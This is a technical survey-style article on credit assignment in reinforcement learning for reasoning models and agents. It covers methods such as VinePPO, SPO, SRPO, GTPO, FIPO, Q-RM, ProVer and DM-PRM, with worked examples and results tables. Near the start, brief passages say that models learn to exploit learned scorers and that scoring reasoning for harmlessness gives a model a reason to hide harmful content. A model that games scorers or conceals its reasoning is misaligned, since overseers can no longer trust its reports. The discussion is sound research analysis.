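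Outcome rewards put no direct pressure on how a model words its reasoning, but they don't keep the reasoning honest or readable either. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the whole text. Scoring the whole text can catch harmful content in the reasoning, but it also gives the model a reason to hide that content.

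The risk is smaller when a scorer can verify what a step asserts. A scorer can easily check a calculation, but it may have no way to check the model's account of why it chose an approach. Developers can also avoid putting pressure on the model by using a step scorer only to inspect or rank finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues did. Training the model on the top-ranked answers, as in expert iteration, reintroduces that pressure.

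## Can credit be given to tokens without labelling steps?

Labels for reasoning steps are expensive, and models learn to exploit the scorers that developers train to replace human labellers. But developers can also get evidence about individual steps from an answer checker. They stop a solution partway, let the model finish it several times, and check how often the final answer is correct. This requires a lot of extra generation, so other researchers look for signs of a token's importance in numbers that training already produces, such as how sure the model was of each token.

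### Finishing the same solution many times

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, keep PPO but replace its value network with repeated sampling. This is practical because a model can restart from any point in an answer by reading the text up to there. VinePPO works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and a program cuts it into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
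2. At the start of each step, the model writes $K$ fresh endings, and the answer checker scores them. The share of right endings is the estimated value of that point.
3. As in TRePO, a step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. All the step's tokens get this advantage. For the last step, the answer's own score replaces the value after it.
4. PPO updates the model on the original answer. The fresh endings serve only as measurements, so the model does not train on them.

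Suppose 6 of 8 endings succeed from just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed from just after it. The two values are 0.75 and 0.25, so the step's advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. VinePPO makes the step less likely, even if the original answer still ended correctly. GRPO would reinforce the step in that case.

The advantages of all the steps add up to the answer's score minus the value at the start, because the values in between cancel, as in potential-based shaping. If the bad step comes first and the answer fails, the total is −0.75, with −0.5 going to the bad step and −0.25 split among the later steps. GRPO, before scaling, would give about −0.75 to every step.

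These estimates are right on average for any $K$, by the same argument that justifies trajectory rewards, but a small sample makes them noisy. With eight endings at each point, the −0.5 has a typical error of about 0.22. The remark about pencils has a true advantage of zero, but VinePPO would typically give it about 0.2 or −0.2 with nine endings before and after it. This is roughly half the noise in a single outcome, which is what GRPO uses. The noise also disappears once the outcome is settled, because all the endings then have the same result. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a solution in which one step provides the key insight and the model always succeeds afterwards. VinePPO gives the later steps no credit, while GRPO would keep reinforcing them.

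### What the extra sampling buys

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on school maths problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO. VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and three other methods with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on the harder problems. All methods trained on the same number of answers, but that number doesn't include the fresh endings VinePPO generates.

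Generating those endings could take a great deal of compute. An answer with 20 steps needs 180 endings at the default $K$ of 9. Each ending is about half as long as the answer on average, so together they contain as much text as about 95 full answers. In practice the slowdown was much smaller than this suggests, because modern software generates many texts at once and PPO spends time on its value network. The table compares VinePPO with PPO on the same hardware.

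| Model | Time per training step | Training steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | Total time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| 7B | up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

With the smaller model, raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time and shortened total training time. But these answers had at most 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model that writes 50,000 tokens has many more steps, and each ending is longer.

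Because the two methods differ only in how they estimate values, the experiment also helps explain why PPO's token-level credit often brings so little benefit. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the true value at each step using 256 sampled endings. PPO's value network looked well trained by the usual statistic, but for most of training it picked the best of five sampled next steps hardly more often than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because late steps vary more and resemble the training data less.

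PPO's estimates came within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, and VinePPO's did so 70% to 90% of the time. An estimate based on nine endings cannot be that close when the true value is 0.5, since the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high score therefore implies that the model was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail at most points. *VinePPO* also reports that most steps barely change the chance of success, which fits this. If few steps matter, most of the credit under a uniform scheme goes to steps that made little difference, but finding the steps that matter takes many measurements.

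### Segments and trees

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of measurements. Its segments do not have to be meaningful steps, so they can be as long or short as the computing budget allows. VinePPO is then a special case of SPO. A point between two routine words is a poor place to measure, so SPO ends a segment once it contains a fixed number of tokens to which the model gave a low probability. A variant applies the segment's advantage only to those unlikely tokens.

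For short solutions, SPO-chain samples separate endings at each segment boundary, as VinePPO does. For long ones, SPO-tree saves samples by letting answers share their beginnings. The model writes several first segments, then several continuations of each, and so on. With four branches at each of three levels, it produces 64 finished answers, 16 of which begin with each first segment. The success rate of those 16 is the segment's value, so each finished answer helps measure every branching point on its path. A segment's credit depends on how its value compares with the values of the other segments that follow the same beginning.

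SPO-chain scored 6 to 12 percentage points higher than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K. SPO-tree scored 7 to 11 points higher than GRPO on MATH500, where Guo and colleagues limited the context to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. These limits are tight for long reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from shorter responses.

### Going back to the mistake

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard the endings they sample after scoring them. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) trains on the endings instead. The method takes one failed answer, returns to a point inside it, samples several new endings and applies GRPO to them as a group. It does not train on the shared beginning. If one of four endings succeeds, each of its tokens gets +1.73 and each token in the other three gets −0.58, as in the pencil example. All tokens in an ending still get the same credit,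 but the ending is shorter than a full answer, and all four start from the same partial solution.

The two versions differ in where they restart. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) restarts from a random step in the failed answer. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the model to find the first wrong step in its own answer and restarts just before it. In both, half of each training group is still complete new answers. Using the whole budget for new endings gave worse results on most tests.

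Samanta and colleagues support targeted restarts with a theorem about an idealised algorithm. Let $p$ be the share of points at which some next step would be clearly better than the model's usual choice. If the algorithm could recognise these points perfectly, it would need $1/p^2$ times fewer samples for its guarantee to hold, and the guaranteed improvement per round would be $1/p$ times as large. With $p=0.1$, that is 100 times fewer samples and 10 times the improvement. The sample count leaves out the work of recognising the points, which the theorem assumes is small.

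A real model recognises its mistakes only some of the time. In a programming experiment, Samanta and colleagues compared SRPO's choices of restart point with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. About half of the restarts came early enough to avoid the error. At least one of four endings succeeded after 28.7% of these restarts, compared with 16.3% of those that kept the error. Even a good restart therefore usually produced four failures, from which the model would learn nothing under a right-or-wrong reward.

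They trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with about eight answers or endings per problem. SRPO also needs at least one failed answer to restart from, which it then discards, and one more response to locate the mistake, but its endings are shorter than full answers. SRPO scored best on 7 of 10 tests with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on 6 of 10 with a smaller model. The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy in per cent on three of the tests, averaged over three runs.

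| Method | Olympiad problems | Commonsense questions | Physics questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.0 | 65.8 | 26.6 |
| GRPO | 25.0 | 66.1 | 26.9 |
| SPO-tree | 25.1 | 66.7 | 24.5 |
| RRPO | 25.7 | 77.7 | 39.8 |
| SRPO | 25.5 | 80.6 | 45.5 |

None of the methods improved the model on the kind of problem it trained on. The large gains came on other subjects, and training on 400 olympiad problems could hardly have taught the model new facts about those. It may have changed something simpler, such as how reliably the model gives its answer in the expected form. The scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points for GRPO on the commonsense questions and 11.8 for SRPO on physics. On the commonsense questions, RRPO did much better than GRPO with the Qwen model and much worse with the smaller model. Samanta and colleagues judge the two methods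 comparable overall.

The programming results are more consistent. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO and RRPO and ended with a higher one. But the models were trained and tested on the same 383 problems, with only the test cases held back, so the experiment measures how fast a model learns particular problems. RRPO did not beat GRPO, which suggests that restarting helps only when the restart point is well chosen.

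### Rewarding uncertainty, by token and by answer

Reading credit from the model's own probabilities avoids the extra sampling. Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of each possible token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Tan and colleagues hypothesise that it is high at the turning points of an argument.

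Their token-level method is Group Token Policy Optimization (GTPO). Let $H_{i,t}$ be the entropy at token $t$ of answer $i$. The token's reward is

$$\tilde r_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\alpha_1+\alpha_2\,\dfrac{H_{i,t}}{\text{mean}_k(H_{k,t})} & \text{in a right answer,}\\[2ex]-\alpha_1-\alpha_2\,\dfrac{1/H_{i,t}}{\text{mean}_k(1/H_{k,t})} & \text{in a wrong answer.}\end{cases}$$

The means cover the same position $t$ in all right answers, or all wrong ones, that are long enough to reach it. GRPO-S applies the same idea to whole answers. It uses $\hat H_i$, the average entropy over answer $i$, and gives the answer a single reward:

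$$\hat r_i=\begin{cases}\beta_1+\beta_2\,\dfrac{\hat H_i}{\text{mean}_k(\hat H_k)} & \text{if it is right,}\\[2ex]-\beta_1-\beta_2\,\dfrac{1/\hat H_i}{\text{mean}_k(1/\hat H_k)} & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

In the experiments, $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ are 1, and $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$ are 0.1. Suppose two right answers have average entropies of 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4, so GRPO-S gives them rewards of 1.15 and 1.05. Two wrong answers with the same entropies get −1.05 and −1.15, so the more confident wrong answer gets the larger penalty. GTPO would give the same rewards to single tokens with these entropies. Both methods then normalise the rewards.

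Tan and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on AIME problems. Each cell gives average accuracy over 32 attempts, then the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, both in per cent.

| Model and test | GRPO | DAPO | GRPO-S | GTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 13.3 / 16.7 | 18.3 / 23.3 | 16.7 / 26.7 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 17.7 / 28.9 | 21.7 / 26.7 | 25.1 / 34.3 | 26.9 / 36.7 |
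| 32B, AIME 2024 | 29.2 / 46.3 | 34.1 / 59.0 | 35.5 / 67.2 | 35.2 / 68.9 |

Both methods beat both baselines throughout, but neither clearly beats the other. On average accuracy, the trajectory-level GRPO-S leads in two comparisons and the token-level GTPO in one, never by more than 1.8 points. In all three comparisons, GTPO solves more problems at least once. The tests are small, and each figure is the highest its run reached during training, which favours runs that fluctuate.

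GRPO-S was steadier than GTPO when Tan and colleagues varied the strength of the bonus, although doubling $\beta_2$ to 0.2 lowered its scores. The lay summary of *GTPO and GRPO-S* also describes GRPO-S as simpler and as stable over long reasoning. Neither method collapsed in the published runs, so "stable" here mainly means less sensitive to the settings.

GTPO and GRPO-S differ in more than the level at which they assign credit. GTPO uses an importance ratio for each token and averages the loss over all tokens, while GRPO-S uses one ratio per answer and gives each answer equal weight. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the scores. Answers were also limited to 4,096 tokens. With that limit, DAPO reached 34.1% on the 2024 AIME, whereas its developers had reported 50% for a model of the same size with a limit of 20,480.

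Tan and colleagues also leave open which entropies the bonus should compare. The formula for GTPO compares the entropy of the 500th token in one answer with that of the 500th token in another, though the two answers may have reached unrelated steps by then. A second version divides each token's entropy by the geometric mean of the entropies within the same answer. That mean can be tiny, because models are nearly certain of most tokens. If half of an answer's tokens have an entropy of 1 and half have 0.001, each uncertain token gets a bonus of about 3.2, more than three times the outcome reward.

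### Is an uncertain token an important one?

Part of the hypothesis behind GTPO follows from the definition of the advantage. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$A=(1-p)\,(Q-Q_{\text{other}}),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward after this token and $Q_{\text{other}}$ is the average expected reward after the alternatives. With rewards between 0 and 1, a token that had a probability of 99% can have an advantage of at most 0.01 in either direction. Routine tokens therefore deserve almost no credit, and a method that shifts weight away from them in right answers is on firm ground.

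A token can be very uncertain and still have zero advantage, as when the model chooses evenly between the fillers "So" and "Then". A right answer to the pencil problem could open in hundreds of ways, so the first words of the idle remark probably have high entropy. The 36 after "3 × 12 =" has almost none, so GTPO would give the remark a larger bonus than the result of the multiplication. The outcome still determines whether a token's credit is positive or negative, and entropy determines only its size.

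In wrong answers, GTPO puts the largest penalties where the model was most certain. A large penalty is right for a rare slip. If the model would write 36 in 99 cases out of 100 but writes 32, the slip may have an advantage close to −1. But the same penalty falls on every routine token in the answer, and routine tokens far outnumber slips. Qi and colleagues, and separately Zhang, Kim and colleagues, also linked collapses in training to punishing text that the model was already confident about. Guo and colleagues' criterion avoids this problem because it uses the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. It picks out the 32 and leaves out the routine tokens, though it would also pick out unusual wording that makes no difference.

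In GRPO-S, the whole-answer version, a model can also earn more by moving into passages where many wordings would do, because all tokens share a bonus for the entropy of the whole answer. In GTPO, by contrast, a token's bonus depends on the text before it, so choosing that token does not earn the bonus. Tan and colleagues argue that both methods preserve the expected gradient of the originals because the average reward stays about the same, but this isn't enough, since the gradient depends on which answers and tokens get more than the average. They also took the recovery of entropy during training as a sign of useful exploration, but the GRPO-S bonus could raise entropy whether or not the extra uncertainty was useful.

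### Weighting tokens by what follows them

Researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team look at the text after a token instead of the uncertainty at the token. In earlier work, they had found that reinforcement learning leaves the model's output distribution unchanged at over 98% of positions, which suggests that few tokens matter. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FIPO*, therefore start from DAPO and multiply each token's advantage by a weight $f_t$:

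$$F_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k)},\qquad f_t=\text{clip}\big(e^{F_t},\,1,\,1.2\big).$$

The logarithm is positive if token $y_k$ has become more likely since the model wrote the answer. With the chosen $\gamma$, a token 32 places ahead counts half as much as the current one. If the text after a token has become more likely, the token's update grows by up to 20%. An average rise in probability of about 0.4% per token is enough to reach this limit. The sum leaves out tokens whose importance ratio exceeds 10, because training without this filter collapsed after about 70 steps.

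The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had never been trained on long reasoning. Average answer length levelled off at about 4,000 tokens with DAPO and rose above 10,000 with FIPO. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Measure | AIME 2024, DAPO → FIPO | AIME 2025, DAPO → FIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 32 attempts | 50 → 56 | 38 → 43 |
| Most common of 32 answers | 60 → 73 | 47 → 50 |
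| Solved at least once in 32 attempts | 80 → 83 | 63 → 67 |

On the 2024 test, average accuracy peaked at 58%. In sample solutions from Ma and colleagues, the model trained with DAPO stops at its first result, while the one trained with FIPO goes on to check its result by another method.

$F_t$ measures how earlier updates on the same batch changed the probability of the text after token $t$. It doesn't measure whether that later reasoning was productive, or whether token $t$ influenced it. At the first update on each batch nothing has changed yet, so every weight is 1. In the main experiment, no weight fell below 1, so the pencil remark's +1.73 could rise to +2.08 but could not fall. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* therefore overstates what the formula does when it says that tokens leading to productive reasoning get more of the reward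 and those leading to dead ends get less. To find out what a token contributed, developers would need to see what happens without it, which is why VinePPO samples endings from before and after a step.

FIPO also gives neighbouring tokens similar weights, because nearly the same text follows them. In effect, it weights stretches of a few dozen tokens, so a filler word next to a decisive calculation gets almost the same boost as the calculation.

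An experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model makes it doubtful that the weights caused the gains. FIPO scored 40% on the 2024 AIME and DAPO 36%, with answers of about 1,200 tokens for both. But FIPO sampled 32 answers per problem and DAPO 16. Ma and colleagues also varied how quickly the influence of later tokens on the weights fades with distance. When it halved every 8 tokens instead of every 32, nearly all the weights stayed close to 1, which should make FIPO almost the same as DAPO, yet FIPO still scored 40%. Halving it every 128 or 256 tokens gave 39% and 42%. On the 2025 test, the four settings scored between 16% and 21% with no clear trend. With weights between 1 and 1.2, as in the large experiment, the smaller model scored 36%, no better than DAPO.

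The large experiment has a similar problem. DAPO took 16 training steps on each batch and FIPO took 8, so FIPO's samples came from more recent versions of the model. When Ma and colleagues ran FIPO with 16 steps, one run reached about 60%, but in others the answers stopped getting longer, and the successes were hard to reproduce. They explain that more recent samples lead to less clipping, which helps answers get longer. If so, DAPO might also have improved with 8 steps, but they report no such run.

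The weights slow training only slightly, according to Ma and colleagues. Most of the extra computation, both in training and afterwards, goes into generating answers that are more than twice as long. Length alone did not produce the gain in accuracy, which improved little when the researchers loosened the clipping or raised the length limit to 25,000 tokens. Those changes made answers grow faster but filled them with repetition and premature checking.

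### Learning token scores from pairs of answers

Developers can also train a separate model to score tokens without anyone labelling a token or a step. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, do this with the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), which learns from pairs of right and wrong answers to the same problem. It gives every token a score $Z$, and training raises the probability

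$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar Z_{\text{right}}-\bar Z_{\text{wrong}})-\gamma\big),$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average score over an answer, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Only the averages have to be correct. A token that appears mostly in right answers can earn a high score, and one that appears mostly in wrong answers a low score, much as averaging over many trajectories separates good steps from fillers. Chen and colleagues argue that $Z$ then ranks tokens as their expected final reward would, on the assumption that the best policy is almost deterministic.

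An earlier approach, which Chen and colleagues call DPO-RM, bases a token's reward on how much preference training has raised its probability. They object that a model can be confident and wrong. In one school problem, DPO-RM gave high rewards to line breaks in both the right and the wrong answer, but not to the key numbers. Q-RM gave the wrong amount, $135, a low score.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and compared Q-RM with DPO-RM and with a learned reward for the whole answer. Each cell shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH. The model scored 63.1 and 27.6 before this training.

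| Reward | With REINFORCE | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 67.6 / 29.6 | 66.3 / 27.2 |
| DPO-RM | 68.5 / 26.6 | 68.7 / 27.4 |
| Q-RM | 72.1 / 34.5 | 72.2 / 33.0 |

Q-RM also reached the same accuracy on GSM8K as the whole-answer reward with about one-twelfth as many training samples. On MATH, training with Q-RM peaked at 31.6%, compared with 28.2% when training with a step scorer built from OpenAI's human labels. The whole-answer reward model was better than Q-RM at picking the right answer from a pair, but training with it produced a worse model, so how accurately a reward model ranks finished answers is a poor guide to how useful it is for training.

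Token scores from a model more than 20 times larger may also transfer some of that model's problem-solving ability. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with reward models and trained models of 8 billion parameters each, and Q-RM still did best. None of their baselines uses an answer checker, although a program could have checked the answers on both tests. Even their GRPO run, which scored 68.9% and 29.7%, took its rewards from the learned whole-answer model. Q-RM therefore outperformed another learned reward, which can itself be wrong.

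## Does the answer change on tasks with many turns?

Most of the experiments so far used models that write one uninterrupted answer. An agent instead works in turns, and in each turn it writes a search query or a command, reads the result, and decides what to do next. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) puts a solution to a competition mathematics problem at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, all in one turn. Fixing real software on the SWE-bench test takes 20 to 100 turns or more, and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If a single score gives little information about which of 30,000 tokens helped, it should give even less about which of 500,000 did.

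### What changes when a model acts

Much of an agent's trajectory is text that the model did not write, such as web pages, search results and error messages, so developers leave those tokens out of the update. This text still affects the outcome. The same query may succeed today and fail tomorrow because a website is down, which adds noise to the reward.

The text may also omit part of the state, because a file or database can change without the log recording it. To resample from the middle of a trajectory, as VinePPO does, developers then have to restore the environment as well as the text. Zhang proves that if they don't, the log may not show whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an agent restarts a server exactly when it has a hidden fault, and every task succeeds. The restarts may have fixed faults that would have made the tasks fail. But the log would be the same if the faults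 were harmless and restarting a healthy server would have made the task fail.

Turns divide a task into ready-made steps, but *TCPO* (2026) points out that scoring each turn does not measure how much it contributed, which is what credit requires. If a program passes eight of ten tests after the third turn and the same eight after the fourth, the fourth turn gets a high score even though it contributed nothing.

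*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) describes a related problem with search agents, which have to find evidence and then use it. A single advantage for the whole trajectory doesn't separate credit for the two skills. Under GRPO, the net credit for attempts that found the evidence is proportional to how much more often they succeed than attempts that didn't find it. If the model can't yet use a document, it therefore gets no net credit for finding it.

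### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. The table shows how often this happens at different success rates.

| Chance of success per attempt | All 8 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Long tasks easily reach the lower rows. With 50 necessary steps at 90% each, only 0.5% of attempts succeed.

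Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, counted such groups at the start of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. (Their software also penalises invalid commands slightly, so these groups still taught the model which commands are valid, but nothing about the task.)

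The problem can arise with only a few turns. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that could search at most three times per question. All eight attempts failed in 3,285 of the run's 8,192 groups, or 40%.

### How noisy is one score for a hundred turns?

The usual argument against trajectory-level credit on long tasks is that noise grows with every extra decision. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a right-or-wrong reward, the ratio of signal to noise for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single turn. Nobody measured this figure. If 100 turns were equally noisy and independent, the noise would be 10 times that of one turn, and averaging it out would take 100 times as many trajectories. Real turns vary in noise and depend on each other, and later in the survey Zhang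 says no fixed multiplier holds for all tasks.

The measured evidence is more limited. Zhang cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained on one score per episode fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions. The study shows that such training can fail, but it doesn't show how the risk grows with the number of turns.

Most experiments on turn-level credit also use fairly short tasks. Zhang puts ALFWorld and WebShop at 5 to 20 turns and 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, no longer than a hard mathematics solution. The model itself can write far fewer tokens than that. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 1,900 tokens per attempt on ALFWorld and 300 on search questions, calculated from the reported totals. The case for finer credit at 100,000 tokens is therefore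 mostly extrapolated from shorter tasks.

### Progressive point matching

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, varied the length of the task directly. Their method gives partial credit for progress towards a known solution:

1. A language model reads a reference solution and lists the intermediate results it reaches, called reasoning points. The last point is the final answer.
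2. The model in training writes its own attempt, and a program cuts it into segments, either at turns or at fixed lengths.
3. A judge, usually another language model, counts how many of the $n$ points the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. This count is $\phi$.
4. Each segment earns the increase in the count, $\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$.

The model doesn't have to follow the reference. In the pencil problem, the points might be "36 pencils in all" and "31 left". The model could instead take the 5 sold pencils from one box, leaving 7, and add the 24 in the other two, which gives 31 without ever producing 36. A rule called shortcutting therefore counts a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so any correct answer gets full credit.

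Suppose four attempts at a harder problem all fail, after reaching 3, 2, 2 and 1 of its four points. An outcome reward gives them all zero. Rewarding the fraction of points reached gives them 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so after subtracting the mean, the best attempt gets +0.25 and the worst −0.25. If each segment is credited separately, the three segments in which the best attempt reached a point each earn 0.25 before subtracting the mean, and the segment where it went wrong earns nothing.

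### How the advantage changes with length

Fu and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the model works on one point per turn and gets each right with probability $p$, independently of the others. They derive how the signal-to-noise ratio changes with the number of points. The last column converts this into the number of trajectories needed at 50 points compared with 10, for $p=0.9$ and ignoring constants.

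| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $p^{n/2}$ | 68 times as many |
| Progress, shared by the whole trajectory | $1/\sqrt n$ | 5 times as many |
| Progress, separate for each turn, each point depends on the last | constant | about the same |
| Progress, separate for each turn, independent points | $\sqrt n$ | one fifth as many |

The derivation leaves out the baseline that GRPO subtracts. With a baseline, shared progress rewards would do better on independent points, needing about the same number of trajectories however long the task is. Outcome rewards would still need exponentially more trajectories as tasks get longer, because successes become exponentially rare.

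The per-turn version in this analysis credits each turn only with its own progress. This reduces noise, but when later progress depends on earlier turns, a good early turn gets no credit for the progress it makes possible. The average update is then no longer the gradient of total progress.

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on two multi-turn tasks, a series of separate arithmetic puzzles and a series of operations on one matrix. The method's lead over outcome rewards grew with the number of turns in both tasks, and it grew faster on the separate puzzles, as the theory predicts.

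They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, a source of artificial word problems of adjustable length. The model solves each problem in one continuous text, so this experiment applies directly to pure reasoning. They cut each text into four equal chunks. The table shows percentage accuracy after the same amount of training.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
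| Outcome only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Progress, whole answer | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Progress, each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On short problems, crediting each segment did slightly worse than rewarding only the outcome. At length 16, most of the gain came from rewarding partial progress in any form, and at length 24 only the segment-level version helped. Two other methods that also used reference solutions scored at most 12.6% at length 16 and 9.8% at length 24, so access to those solutions does not explain these results by itself.

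The result depends on two details. Fu and colleagues add the outcome reward to the progress reward, and they do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy at length 24 was only 6.3% without the outcome reward and 7.1% with the division.

Progress rewards produced small and inconsistent gains on ordinary competition mathematics. Qwen3-4B scored 53.5% on the 2025 AIME with progress rewards and 56.0% with GRPO. On the HMMT competition, it scored 37.9% with progress rewards and 35.4% with GRPO. Progress rewards were more useful on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. On these problems, about 95% of trajectories provided a training signal, compared with 0.2% under outcome rewards, and the trained model outperformed those trained with any of the alternatives.

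### The price of partial credit

Potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best, because at the end of each attempt it subtracts all the credit given for progress. Fu and colleagues let failed attempts keep their credit, because it gives the model something to learn from. They prove a weaker guarantee that if some policy solves the problem essentially every time, the policies that earn the most progress reward are exactly those that earn the most outcome reward.

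The guarantee doesn't cover problems that the model cannot learn to solve reliably. Suppose a bold approach solves a problem half the time and otherwise makes no progress, while a cautious one always reaches three of the four points but never the answer. The bold approach earns 0.5 on average and the cautious one 0.75. Adding the outcome reward raises the bold approach's average to 1, so training would favour it. But if it succeeded only 30% of the time, it would average 0.6, and training would favour the cautious approach.

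Limiting the length of attempts during training can cause a similar problem. On the near-impossible problems, a model trained with 8,000 tokens per attempt did worse than one trained with 4,000 when both were tested with 16,000. The 8,000-token model had learned to guess an answer early. Fu and colleagues suggest that 4,000 tokens were too few to finish a problem, so the other model could earn reward only by making real progress.

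The method also needs a reference solution for every training problem, and Gemini models wrote the solutions for the mathematics experiments. A promising approach that differs from the reference earns no reward until it reaches the answer or returns to the reference's steps.

### ProVer: a judge proposes, resampling decides

ProVer, a method from Jung and colleagues, scores turns without a reference solution. It uses a judge, GPT-5.4-mini, only to choose which turns to test. The judge compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task and selects up to four consecutive turns that may explain the different outcomes. The software restores the environment to its state just before those turns and just after them, and the model in training finishes the task eight times from each point. If the model succeeds more often from the later point, ProVer adds the difference in success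 rates to the advantage of those turns.

This applies VinePPO's measurement to one promising segment instead of every step. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in the same state, SPO-chain measures many segments by resampling, and CriticSearch uses a judge's scores directly as credit.

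| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

ProVer gained 5.4 and 4.3 points over GRPO. In the second row, GRPO gets as many extra attempts as ProVer uses for its measurements, so extra sampling alone does not explain the gain. This comparison is a weak test of the noise argument, however, because with the larger model ProVer generated only 2% to 17% more text than GRPO.

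The choice of segment mattered. When Jung and colleagues picked segments at random but kept the resampling, the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. Using a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, did not improve results over GPT-5.4-mini. The reported spread comes from repeated tests, not repeated training runs, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

ProVer ignores negative differences, so its estimates are too high. If the model succeeds half the time from both points, the segment deserves no credit, but with eight samples from each point, it receives an average bonus of about 0.1 by chance. The method also does nothing when every attempt fails, because it requires a successful attempt to examine. It should in principle work for pure reasoning, where restoring the state is easier, but Jung and colleagues tested it only on agents.

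### DM-PRM: asking whether each step helped

Fan and colleagues do get a signal from groups without a success. Their method, DM-PRM, sends the log of an attempt to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For every step, it asks whether the step made progress towards completing the task. If the answer for step $k$ is $p_k$, the step's extra credit is

$$c_k=\frac{p_k-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)},$$

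where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all attempts at the task. DM-PRM adds a multiple of $c_k$ to the advantage from GRPO or another method.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured the percentage of tasks it completed. Like GiGPO, GraphGPO assigns credit to each turn using states that several attempts share.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
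|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

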